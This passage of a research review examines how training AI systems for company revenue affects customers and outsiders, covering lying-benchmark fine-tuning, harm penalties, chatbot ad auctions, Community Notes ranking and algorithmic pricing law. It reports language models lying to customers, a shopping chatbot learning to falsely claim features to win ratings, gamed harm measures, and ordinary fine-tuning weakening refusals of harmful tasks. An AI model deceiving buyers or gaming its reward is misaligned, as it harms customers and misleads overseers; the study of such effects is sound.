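| Outcome, pairs | 0 (−8 to +8) | −5 (−14 to +2) |
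| Lies detected, imitation | +5 (−4 to +13) | −2 (−11 to +6) |
| Lies detected, pairs | +8 (−1 to +15) | −1 (−10 to +7) |
| Outcome, reinforcement learning | +2 (−6 to +10) | −2 (−10 to +6) |

Training the AI to imitate conversations in which customers got what they were owed reduced lying from 51% to 40%, the only effect clearly different from zero. Training it to benefit the company didn't measurably increase lying.

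That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence that such training is safe. One of the intervals includes an increase of 15 points. None of the estimates for company-directed training is below zero, and a smaller experiment with Qwen3.5-27B also found increases of 2 to 3 points. These comparisons share baselines, so they don't independently confirm each other, but they hardly suggest that the training made the model more honest.

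The training was also brief and had few successes to imitate for the company's preferred outcome. The original Llama obtained that outcome in only 10% of the conversations used for training, compared with 49% for the customer's preferred outcome. The researchers didn't adjust the learning rate or the size of the trainable part of the model to get a stronger effect, and they caution against concluding that other training couldn't increase lying.

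Counting lies may also miss some of the damage. The researchers trained the model to imitate conversations that GPT-5.1 had graded for lying. Under neutral instructions, the lies it still told then succeeded about 77% of the time, up from 41%. This happened whether the researchers had selected the conversations for lies or for honesty, so they attribute the increase to training on such dialogues in general.

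### When harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections even if nobody rewards anything harmful. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models to imitate successful work on ordinary tasks. They trained the three open models separately on navigating websites and on writing code, and trained GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash only on writing code, which made eight comparisons. They then asked the models to do harmful things, such as sharing files illegally.

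Completion of harmful tasks rose in all eight cases, and refusals fell in six. After learning to navigate websites, Llama 3.1 8B completed 62% of the harmful web tasks, up from 24%, and refused 8%, down from 32%. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 78% of the harmful coding tasks, up from 50%, and refused 3%, down from 20%. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate rose less, from 30% to 42%.

Part of the increase came from greater skill. Before training, the models were so bad at navigating websites that they would have failed at many harmful tasks even if they had tried. Qwen2.5-7B refused 13% of the harmful web tasks after training, up from 3%, yet the share it completed rose from 14% to 57%. Greater skill can't explain the fall in Llama's refusals.

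These results are more relevant to outsiders than to customers, because the requests came from the agent's own user and the harm would often fall on someone else. A business that fine-tuned an agent to complete more orders could also make it more willing to carry out fraudulent ones, even if the training never rewarded fraud.

The training method probably matters. Hahm and colleagues trained their models to imitate worked examples. Cho and colleagues also found more harmful replies after this kind of training, but not after reinforcement learning on maths and coding. A firm could use either method to train a model on its sales.

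Hahm and colleagues could restore many of the refusals with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Starting every reply with "I can't" made Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but it also cut success on harmless ones from 22% to 10%. They then had another model search for better opening phrases, which raised refusals of harmful web tasks by 68 percentage points on average and lowered performance on ordinary ones by less than 2 points. However, the operator would have to want such a safeguard, and a test that recorded only completed tasks would show the drop in performance but not the benefit of refusing harmful tasks.

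### Long training on real revenue

Without experiments on real purchases, we do not know whether a well-protected model would stay honest through months of training on revenue. KnownLieBench's fine-tuning experiments started from models that already lied in about half or a fifth of conversations. The experiments did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which hardly ever lied.

A low starting rate would probably delay the problem but might not prevent it. Suppose honest pitches sell 10% of the time and false ones 20%, as in the earlier example, and a firm retrains every month with λ = 20. If one pitch in 1,000 is false at the start, false pitches make up 0.7% of the total after one month, 5% after two and 29% after three. A test that stopped after the first month would find almost nothing. The share would fall instead if buyers detected the lies and stayed away, but tests with simulated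 customers can't show whether real buyers would do so.

*Moloch's Bargain* used small models and simulated buyers. The missing experiment would start with a model that has strong protections and train it on actual sales, refunds and cancellations. After each round, the researchers would check the model's claims against the facts and follow customers long enough to find those who never complained. They would also need to test selection by results, which could defeat the protections without changing the model.

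A developer that fine-tunes closed models for other companies has both the original and the customer's version, so it could already run a test like KnownLieBench on each and compare the results after every update. It would still not see what happened to people who never spoke to the model, such as a competitor's customers or the buyers facing its prices.

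## Can the training objective count people other than the principal?

A developer's protections mostly govern how a model treats its users, so they do little for people who never talk to it. A firm that trains its own system could include other people's gains and losses in the reward. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and the results differ considerably when the parties' interests conflict.

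### Charging for harm or capping it

The simplest design subtracts a charge for harm:

new reward = R − μ × H

R is the original reward, H is the harm, and μ is how much reward the firm will give up to avoid one unit of harm. Suppose μ is 0.02 for the shop whose model writes honest, exaggerated and false sales pitches. An exaggerated pitch does 1 unit of harm, so it scores 0.12 instead of 0.14. A false pitch does 5 units, so it scores 0.10 instead of 0.20, no better than an honest one. The table shows the results of one round of training at λ = 20.

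| Training | False pitches | Purchases per pitch | Expected harm per pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.105 | 0.14 |
| Purchases only | 6.3% | 0.113 | 0.49 |
| Charge of 0.02 per unit of harm | 1.0% | 0.106 | 0.18 |
| Same charge, but the shop measures harm at half its true size | 2.5% | 0.109 | 0.27 |
| Cap on harm at its starting level | 0.5% | 0.105 | 0.14 |

The charge prevents about nine-tenths of the added harm, but also about four-fifths of the added sales. Harm still ends slightly above its starting level because exaggeration yields a net gain even after the charge.

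The cap in the last row works differently. The firm decides how much harm to allow, d, and training does the best it can within that limit:

maximise average R − (1/λ) × KL, subject to average H ≤ d

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how an earlier method, Safe RLHF, does this for chatbots. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its replies.) One model learns to score how helpful a reply is, and another learns to score how harmful it is. During training, the program adjusts the charge for harm to keep average harm within the cap. A cap and a charge can therefore produce the same model. In the shop's case, a charge of about 0.027 has the same effect as the cap.

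With the cap, the shop gains almost nothing, because misleading buyers is the only way to sell more in this example. A model that could also learn to write honest pitches more clearly would keep more of its gains.

A cap on average harm can also allow harm to a few people. The chatbot that gave bad advice only to the 2% of users who rewarded it might stay within such a cap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists newer variants, including one that constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average.

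### Sum, product or worst-off

A firm can also give each party a score, or utility, and combine the scores. The three usual ways are to add them (u₁ + u₂), multiply them (u₁ × u₂) or take the lower one (min(u₁, u₂)). These can give very different results, as in the earlier example of the subscription seller, whose costs are $6 per subscription. The firm's utility in that example is its profit, and the buyers' utility is their combined surplus.

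| What the pricing system maximises | Price | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | $18 | $720 | $360 |
| Sum | $6 | $0 | $1,440 |
| Product | $12 | $540 | $810 |
| The worse-off party's utility | $14 | $640 | $640 |

Maximizing the sum of both sides' gains creates the most total value but leaves the firm with no profit. Maximizing the product can't leave the firm without profit, because the product is zero if either side gets nothing. Maximizing the gain of whichever side is worse off splits the gains equally here, but the total is smaller.

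The three rules also respond differently to bad measurement. If the firm records only half of the buyers' surplus, the sum raises the price from $6 to $14. The product keeps it at $12, because halving one side's utility halves the product at every price. The worst-off rule lowers the price to $10.80, because the buyers look worse off than they are.

Treating all the buyers as one party matters too. If each buyer counted separately, the worst-off one would get practically nothing at any of these prices, so the rule couldn't choose between the prices. Someone who values the subscription at barely $6, for example, gains almost nothing from buying it.

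The economist John Harsanyi made the classic argument for the sum. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, suppose that individuals and society both make consistent choices under risk, that society treats everyone alike, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then the only way to combine people's utilities is to add them. Other rules give priority to people who have less. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a language model for whichever group it currently serves worst, so that a majority's tastes don't override a minority's. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) finds that learning from data proceeds at the same statistical rate under all three rules, so technical difficulty gives little reason to prefer one.

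*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to maximize the square root of the product of user welfare and model welfare. Training raised this combined score by 7.2% over the comparison methods on four sets of tasks, and raised people's satisfaction ratings by 11.3%. But the two welfare scores had little room to conflict because answer quality made up half of the user's score and 40% of the model's. The model's score did not include revenue, and neither score counted effects on anyone outside the conversation.

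### Leaving things usable for others

Some researchers have trained agents to care what state they leave the world in. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's reward at the end of its task:

α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected future reward of others

The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". With α₂ at zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

A test of the idea used a small grid world where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with a single key. An agent lost 1 point for every step. In one version, both agents worked at the same time, and the first agent's reward included a share of the second agent's reward.

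| Weight on the second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The selfish agent left with the key, so the other agent could never finish. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and saved the other 90, so a weight of just over 1/90 on the other agent's points was enough to change the first agent's behaviour. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the other use the key first, which lowered its own score by 8 points and raised the other's by 8.

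Putting more weight on another person's losses is not always better. In another test, Alice lost 20 points whenever someone walked through her garden. An agent with a weight of 1 on Alice's losses walked around the garden. With a weight of 10, the agent spent 50 points on a fence, which also forced a third agent, Bob, to take a longer route.

One variant lowers an agent's reward for leaving someone worse off than at the start, but doesn't raise it for making someone better off. In a test with a shared doll, the agent trained on the ordinary version moved the doll closer to most of the agents, while the agent trained on the loss-only version left it in place because moving it would have hurt one of them. For a firm, the loss-only version is closer to a duty not to harm outsiders than to a duty to serve them.

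*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes another version, which rewards the agent based on how likely it is that the next person can still start what they want to do. A kitchen robot trained this way would clean up and leave some milk. The agent needs to know only which tasks others are likely to attempt, not how much they value each one.

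All of this assumes the designers know something about the other parties' aims, which Alamdari and colleagues did not try to learn from real people. The end-of-task penalty can also give an agent a reason never to finish. The researchers prove that this won't happen if, among other conditions, every step has a negative reward and finishing is always possible, but a business agent that earns money as it works wouldn't meet the negative-reward condition.

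### Listeners, artists and sellers

Recommender systems offer evidence from real data, because platforms such as Spotify depend on suppliers as well as users. In *Mostra*, Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) used Spotify listening records to rank songs for four goals: satisfying listeners, exposing emerging artists, introducing unfamiliar music, and promoting songs the platform wanted to boost. They counted listeners who didn't skip a song as satisfied. The table shows each method's score, out of 100, for putting suitable songs near the top of the list.

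| Method | Satisfaction | Emerging artists | Unfamiliar music | Boosted songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction only | 68.8 | 45.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 |
| Training on the sum of the goals | 53.7 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| Mostra, 1% limit | 69.6 | 46.6 | 16.8 | 31.1 |
| Mostra, 10% limit | 66.3 | 53.9 | 24.0 | 39.8 |

Training on the sum helped artists greatly, but listeners lost 15 points. Mostra instead limits the choice to songs whose predicted satisfaction is within a set percentage of the best remaining song's, then picks from those to serve the other goals. With a 10% limit, listeners lost 2.5 points and emerging artists gained 8. But two of the four goals are the platform's own, so a system with several objectives may still mostly serve its owner.

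In *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) kept revenue as the goal but guaranteed every seller and every type of user a minimum, set as a fraction of what each would get if the platform put that group first. In a simulated shop based on Amazon reviews, two earlier methods designed to be fair to sellers and users without considering revenue reduced the platform's revenue by about 38%. With the minimum set at one fifth, the loss stayed within 10%.

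Users did fairly well under most of the methods, even the one that only maximised revenue, because in this data they mostly wanted what the platform wanted to sell. Sellers, not users, needed the guarantee. According to *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024), fairness to sellers makes recommendations only slightly worse for users when users' tastes are diverse, because someone is then likely to want each product.

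### Whom do chatbot advertising auctions count?

Advertising in chatbots is a good test because designers have to write down whose interests the system will maximise. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines social welfare as the sum of advertisers' and the platform's utility. This leaves out users' utility, even though 31 of the 48 people in the paper's survey called such ads unacceptable and only two called them acceptable. The design does protect users in other ways, by clearly labelling ads, letting the platform screen them beforehand, and keeping them separate from the chatbot's answer.

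Other designs include users indirectly, through the quality of the answer. *LLM-Auction* (2025) maximises advertisers' value minus penalties for badly inserted advertisements and for drifting from the original model. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, add the value of the ordinary, unsponsored content. An advertisement can enter only if

bid × relevance ≥ value of the ordinary content

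This keeps out many poor advertisements, but a high enough bid can make up for low relevance. Han and Dai also measure quality by similarity to an answer without advertisements, which doesn't show whether the user ends up better off.

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maximises revenue plus a weighted score for the answer's quality to the user. The system sells advertisers a stronger presence in the answer by amplifying parts of the network linked to their brands. In one example, a user asks where to donate after a humanitarian crisis, and the Red Cross appears earlier in the answer if it pays more. A language model rates quality by how relevant and coherent the answer is, so a fluent answer could score well even if the user did not know that a charity had paid for its place.

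Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, come closest to counting users directly. They add the user's own value to the advertisers', so a pushy recommendation for one restaurant can lower the total by annoying the user, even if it helps that restaurant. Language models stand in for both the user and the advertisers.

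None of these definitions includes a restaurant that doesn't advertise, even if a misleading recommendation sends its customers elsewhere.

### Who sets the weights?

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that a firm's employees usually choose the weights in its recommender system, using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it weighted each one five times as heavily as a like. Internal evidence later linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxic content.

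Publishing the weights would at least let outsiders argue about them. Minimum guarantees are easier to argue about, because a seller can understand "every seller gets at least a fifth of a fair share" but not a weight of 0.3 on seller welfare.

An objective that counts more people can be worse than a narrow one if it still leaves some people out. Suppose two pricing programs each maximised both firms' combined profit instead of their own firm's profit. In the market that Calvano and colleagues studied, buyers would then pay the monopoly price and lose more than half of their surplus.

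### How can a firm measure harm it doesn't see?

Customers' ratings miss harm that appears later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. A customer's true utility was −1 if they bought something that lacked a feature they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product at the best price. When customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

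The researchers then showed the simulated customers what would happen after the purchase before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and true utility now both rose, and a study with real people also favoured this method. A shop could do something similar by asking for ratings a month after delivery. Later ratings would help with a missing feature, but not with an overcharge the buyer never discovers, and people who aren't customers would still not give ratings.

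Missing data also makes guarantees hard to check. Chen and colleagues point out that a platform sees only whether people buy what it shows them, so it can't directly verify that every seller and user gets the promised minimum. Their system therefore shows some products at random to learn how people respond. For the same reason, a firm could audit a random sample of sales, including sales that nobody complained about.

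Some signals of harm, such as successful fraud claims, are accurate but rare. Milli and colleagues show that, if nobody manipulates the signals, the weight on a signal that is best for users is proportional to how well the signal tracks real value, divided by the variance of the system's predictions of that signal. By that rule, a firm might give fraud claims less weight than more common but cruder signals, such as early cancellations.

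### Will training game the harm measure?

Training will still favour a harmful behaviour that sells well and escapes the measure. Suppose the shop's harm detector catches every exaggeration but misses every false pitch. With the same charge of 0.02, one round of training raises false pitches to 6.7%, slightly more than with no charge, because the charge penalises the exaggerations they compete with. Expected harm is 0.45, close to the 0.49 without a charge, but the shop would measure only 0.12.

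An objective that counts only some kinds of harm is worse than one that counts all harm at half its size, because it rewards switching to the kinds it leaves out. The simulated coffee roasters made a similar switch when a new accounting rule led them to replace one sham trade with another. Training Zhu and colleagues' *GTAlign* model produced a shortcut too. The model sometimes gave both sides identical scores for every possible action, which made any conflict between them disappear from the scores, so the researchers had to penalise identical scores.

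In Liang and colleagues' method, the simulation of what happens after the purchase doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making a false promise. Real outcomes have the same advantage, as long as the model can't influence which ones the firm records.

People outside the firm also game measures. In Milli and colleagues' model, two content producers compete for the top place in a ranking and can manipulate the signals it uses. At equilibrium they put equal effort into manipulation, so the user sees the same ranking as without it, but both producers have wasted their effort. A firm that counted only users would have no reason to prefer signals that are hard to manipulate. The result depends on manipulation being equally hard for both producers, which is unlikely if one is a newspaper and the other is a spam farm.

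### Why would a firm do any of this unprompted?

Considering other people sometimes benefits the firm too. Spotify needs artists to supply music and listeners to keep subscribing, so neglecting either group could eventually cost it money. Where protecting people requires little sacrifice, as in returning the key, a small amount of goodwill may be enough. In data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, Milli and colleagues found that the weights that best served users also reduced misinformation, although the researchers had not aimed for that.

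When the firm's interests conflict with other people's, the firm has to give something up. In Yun and colleagues' auctions, putting more weight on users lowered the platform's revenue, in one case to zero. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a chatbot platform that sells both advertising and subscriptions. In this model, a cap on advertising can help consumers, but any cap strict enough to change the platform's behaviour lowers its profit, so a platform that cares only about profit would not choose one. A slight tightening of the cap raises the sum of consumer surplus and profit only if advertisements badly degrade the answers.

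The firm has even less reason to count people it doesn't depend on, since they can't cancel a subscription or withdraw songs. A shop that penalizes its model for harm would also lose sales to rivals that don't, unless every shop had to apply the same penalty.

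## What does ranking by agreement across groups achieve?

Social networks mostly rank posts by how likely people are to click, reply, share or linger. A post that insults a rival group can do well on all of these, because one side shares it and the other replies in anger. The ranking counts those angry replies as a success, even though the post harms the people it insults, and harms everyone else if it makes politics more hostile.

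In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed together. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary).

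| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

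Twitter's own tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet users wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen in date order.

One possible fix for engagement ranking is to rank tweets by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping, for each user, the ten most wanted of the roughly 20 tweets. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan than those chosen by the engagement ranking. But nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking readers what they want therefore protects them but does little to protect the other people whom hostile tweets often target.

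When readers wanted two tweets equally, choosing the less hostile one greatly reduced hostility without showing them more tweets from their own side. These effects are all immediate reactions to single tweets, so the audit can't show whether engagement ranking has a lasting effect on anyone's attitudes.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking directly accounts for the other side's reaction. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. One method, "diverse approval", promotes content that is approved of by people who normally disagree. They describe the economic purpose as countering the externality created by rewarding divisive behaviour.

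People can approve of a post they disagree with. A conservative may find a liberal's post fair and worth reading without changing their own mind. Ranking by diverse approval also differs from showing people more posts from the other side, which can make relations worse.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), originally called Birdwatch, is the best-known use of diverse approval. It selects fact-checking notes but does not rank the feed. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

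Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The constant μ measures how readily people rate notes as helpful overall, and i_u is the rater's leniency. The last term compares the rater's viewpoint, f_u, with the note's, f_n, and is positive when they lie on the same side and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's general quality, and it alone determines whether the note appears.

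The program works from all the ratings so far, with no data on anyone's politics. It searches for the values that best reproduce those ratings, so people who keep rating notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. It also penalises large values, and the penalty on quality and leniency is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03, each multiplied by the square of the value). The program therefore attributes a rating to quality only when viewpoint can't explain it.

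X shows a note if its quality score is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if the score is −0.08 or below. Notes with scores in between need more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same thresholds and penalties in November 2026.

Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of zero, and the program has already placed each rater at +1 or −1. Two notes each get ten ratings, eight of them helpful.

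| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 side | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 side | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0.51 | 0 |
| General quality, i_n | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Raters' viewpoints explain most of Note A's ratings, leaving little for quality to explain. Both sides liked Note B equally, which only quality can explain.

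Note A would have scored almost the same, 0.26, if equal numbers from each side had voted and each side had voted as a bloc. The quality score is therefore close to the average a note would get if both sides turned out equally. With equal turnout in this example, a note needs 66% approval overall, which could come from everyone on one side and about a third of the other, so the score doesn't require equal support.

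### Effects on belief and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed 15,935 users in April 2022. Some saw a misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note to which the algorithm had given a high score. Those who saw the note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

An earlier survey compared the algorithm with a simple vote, which selected any note that at least 84% of raters called helpful. The algorithm's notes reduced agreement with the misleading claim by 41%, and the simple vote's notes by 22%. Republicans found the algorithm's notes more helpful than the alternatives by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by 3.

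The notes had no significant effect when the researchers asked people whether the tweet was accurate instead of whether they agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a particular fact is wrong but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

Notes also reduce sharing. In Twitter's live tests, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from 2023 with a proposed note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't.

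| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because notes appear late. Based on the two figures for reposts, about three-quarters of a post's reposts happened before its note appeared. The delay may also explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant change in likes or retweets of misleading posts when Twitter expanded the feature.

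A note that both sides approve of can still make the conversation angrier. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a 2025 review of the research, notes increase anger in the replies to a post by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%. Some of that anger may be directed at the person who posted the falsehood.

### Most notes never appear

*Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) reports that only 11.3% of notes reached helpful status. Those notes appeared an average of 15.5 hours after the post, while half of all retweets came within the first five hours. Of the posts that Slaughter and colleagues followed, 16.9% received a note. The 2025 review cites a lower figure, reporting that a note appeared on only 9% of posts for which someone had proposed one.

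More recent figures for health posts are similar. In *Better with Experience* (2026), 10.1% of health notes reached helpful status. The first note typically took six to seven hours to arrive, and a verdict took about another six to seven hours.

Some of the rejected notes were surely wrong or unnecessary. But the review also cites evidence that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarising topics, such as national elections. If one side won't accept a correction, the algorithm withholds it from everyone. The rule gives Community Notes credibility with both sides, but it leaves some of the most divisive falsehoods without a note.

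### Re-ranking whole feeds

Several experiments run with Meta around the 2020 US election changed the feed itself, for example by putting Facebook and Instagram posts in date order, but had no measurable effect on polarisation. Targeting hostile content has worked better. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* used a browser extension to move hostile posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people before the 2024 election. Showing people fewer of these posts warmed their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

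In the largest comparison, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit, for up to six months around the same election. The table shows the effect of each alternative on affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one) and on time spent. Asterisks mark polarisation effects significant at the 5% level.

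| Change to the feed | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Raise constructive posts only | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Add posts that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add news from varied, reliable sources | −0.044* | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
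| Diverse approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |

Together, the five reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the change undoes roughly two and a half years of growth. The effect is still small. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or stereotype-challenging posts.

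Only the ranking in the last row, diverse approval, uses agreement across groups, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. That estimate is too uncertain to show that diverse approval works less well than the other rankings, because its margin of error includes an effect as large as the best of theirs. Diverse approval also reduced time on X by half a minute a day, or about 17%, so a platform that judged it by time spent would have rejected it.

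This version of diverse approval used GPT-4o-mini's predictions rather than people's actual approval. It replaced political posts with others that the model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable. The researchers did not systematically check those predictions, and a test with real ratings could turn out differently. The new posts also came from a shared pool, often from accounts the user didn't follow, which may have made the feed less interesting.

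Stray and colleagues' main finding on engagement is that the alternatives increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day. But they report the same figure for the first two alternatives alone, and a plain average of all five is only about 0.13. The separate results are a better guide. Four of the five alternatives increased time on X, though the same four reduced time on Facebook, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

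These experiments probably miss some of the benefit of changing a whole platform. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people who write posts had no reason to change their style for a few thousand participants. If a platform rewarded approval from both sides, politicians and journalists might write differently. Ovadya and Thorburn expect large platforms to adopt bridging only if it is profitable, costs them nothing or they face outside pressure, and they think competition for attention would make it harder to maintain.

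### Whose agreement counts?

Community Notes gives each rater and note a single viewpoint number. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still uses only one number to avoid fitting the model to noise, and that X expects to add dimensions as it gets more data. Until then, the algorithm protects each side of the main divide much better than it protects groups with members on both sides.

Suppose 5% of the raters in the earlier example belong to a religious minority spread evenly across both sides. All of them find Note B offensive and rate it unhelpful, while everyone else rates it as before. Its quality score falls only from 0.52 to 0.49, so X still shows it. Ovadya and Thorburn similarly worry that if people on the left and right both dislike a minority, hostility towards that minority can count as bridging.

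Shared mistakes are a related problem, because the algorithm relies only on ratings. If both sides believe the same myth, a note that corrects it may fail while a note that repeats it succeeds. The survey results suggest that the notes were usually informative, but those notes covered topics where people could recognise a good correction.

Groups can also try to manipulate the ratings. Even a small fraction of low-quality raters can keep helpful notes from appearing, according to the 2025 review. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists X's defences, including detecting groups of accounts that rate together and holding back some notes until more ratings arrive. The original algorithm also ignored raters whose early ratings matched the eventual outcome less than 66% of the time. This and other filters removed about half of all raters. Such a rule can exclude honest people who often disagree with the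 majority as well as vandals.

Many harms that firms cause don't divide people along political lines. Democrats and Republicans pay the same inflated price when two pricing programs stop competing, and both can miss the small print on a subscription page. If a misleading advertisement for a phone charger pleased both sides equally, as it might, diverse approval would rank it highly because the two groups don't disagree about it. People who aren't on the platform can't rate anything, so this method, too, leaves out their losses.

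### Training language models on approval from both sides

Approval across groups can also serve as a training reward. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, 2022) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that took several people's opinions on a question, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and wrote a statement the whole group might accept. It was trained to maximise the group's expected approval. People preferred the model's statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time.

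The experiment also tested the effect of leaving people out of the objective. When the model secretly received only some members' opinions, the others were more likely to reject its statement. Agreement among the members whose opinions it received was a poor guide to what the rest would accept.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed training models on Community Notes ratings while leaving human raters to decide which notes appear. X has since put much of this into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI writer that learns partly from the community's ratings, and reports that AI writers overall supported 86% growth in the number of notes shown. Most of the AI writers' successful notes were on posts for which no human had proposed a note.

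In a separate field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.1% of a language model's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. The model's notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores, so the gap doesn't show that the model's notes were worse. Writing notes faster doesn't shorten the wait for volunteers to rate them.

Requiring approval from opposing groups removes the reward for flattering only one side. Training on these ratings still carries the same risk as training on sales, because a model can learn to say what both sides like to hear. If confident but false notes appeal to both sides more than careful ones, the model will learn to write them.

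## When is algorithmic pricing illegal?

Buyers pay more when two pricing programs stop competing, even if nobody planned it. Under US law, whether those prices are legal depends mainly on whether the sellers agreed on them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts take this to require some form of agreement. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement, but it still requires direct or indirect contact between the firms.

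Firms can collude tacitly without agreeing or communicating with each other. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit restated the usual rule that similar pricing by rivals does not prove a conspiracy. Courts also have a practical reason to leave tacit collusion alone. A judge can order firms to stop sharing their plans, but could hardly order them to ignore each other's prices, which firms also watch when they compete.

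### Four routes to a high price

The table ranks four situations from most to least legally risky in the United States. Buyers might pay the same price in all four.

| Situation | Legal position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Illegal, and can be a crime | Poster sellers on Amazon |
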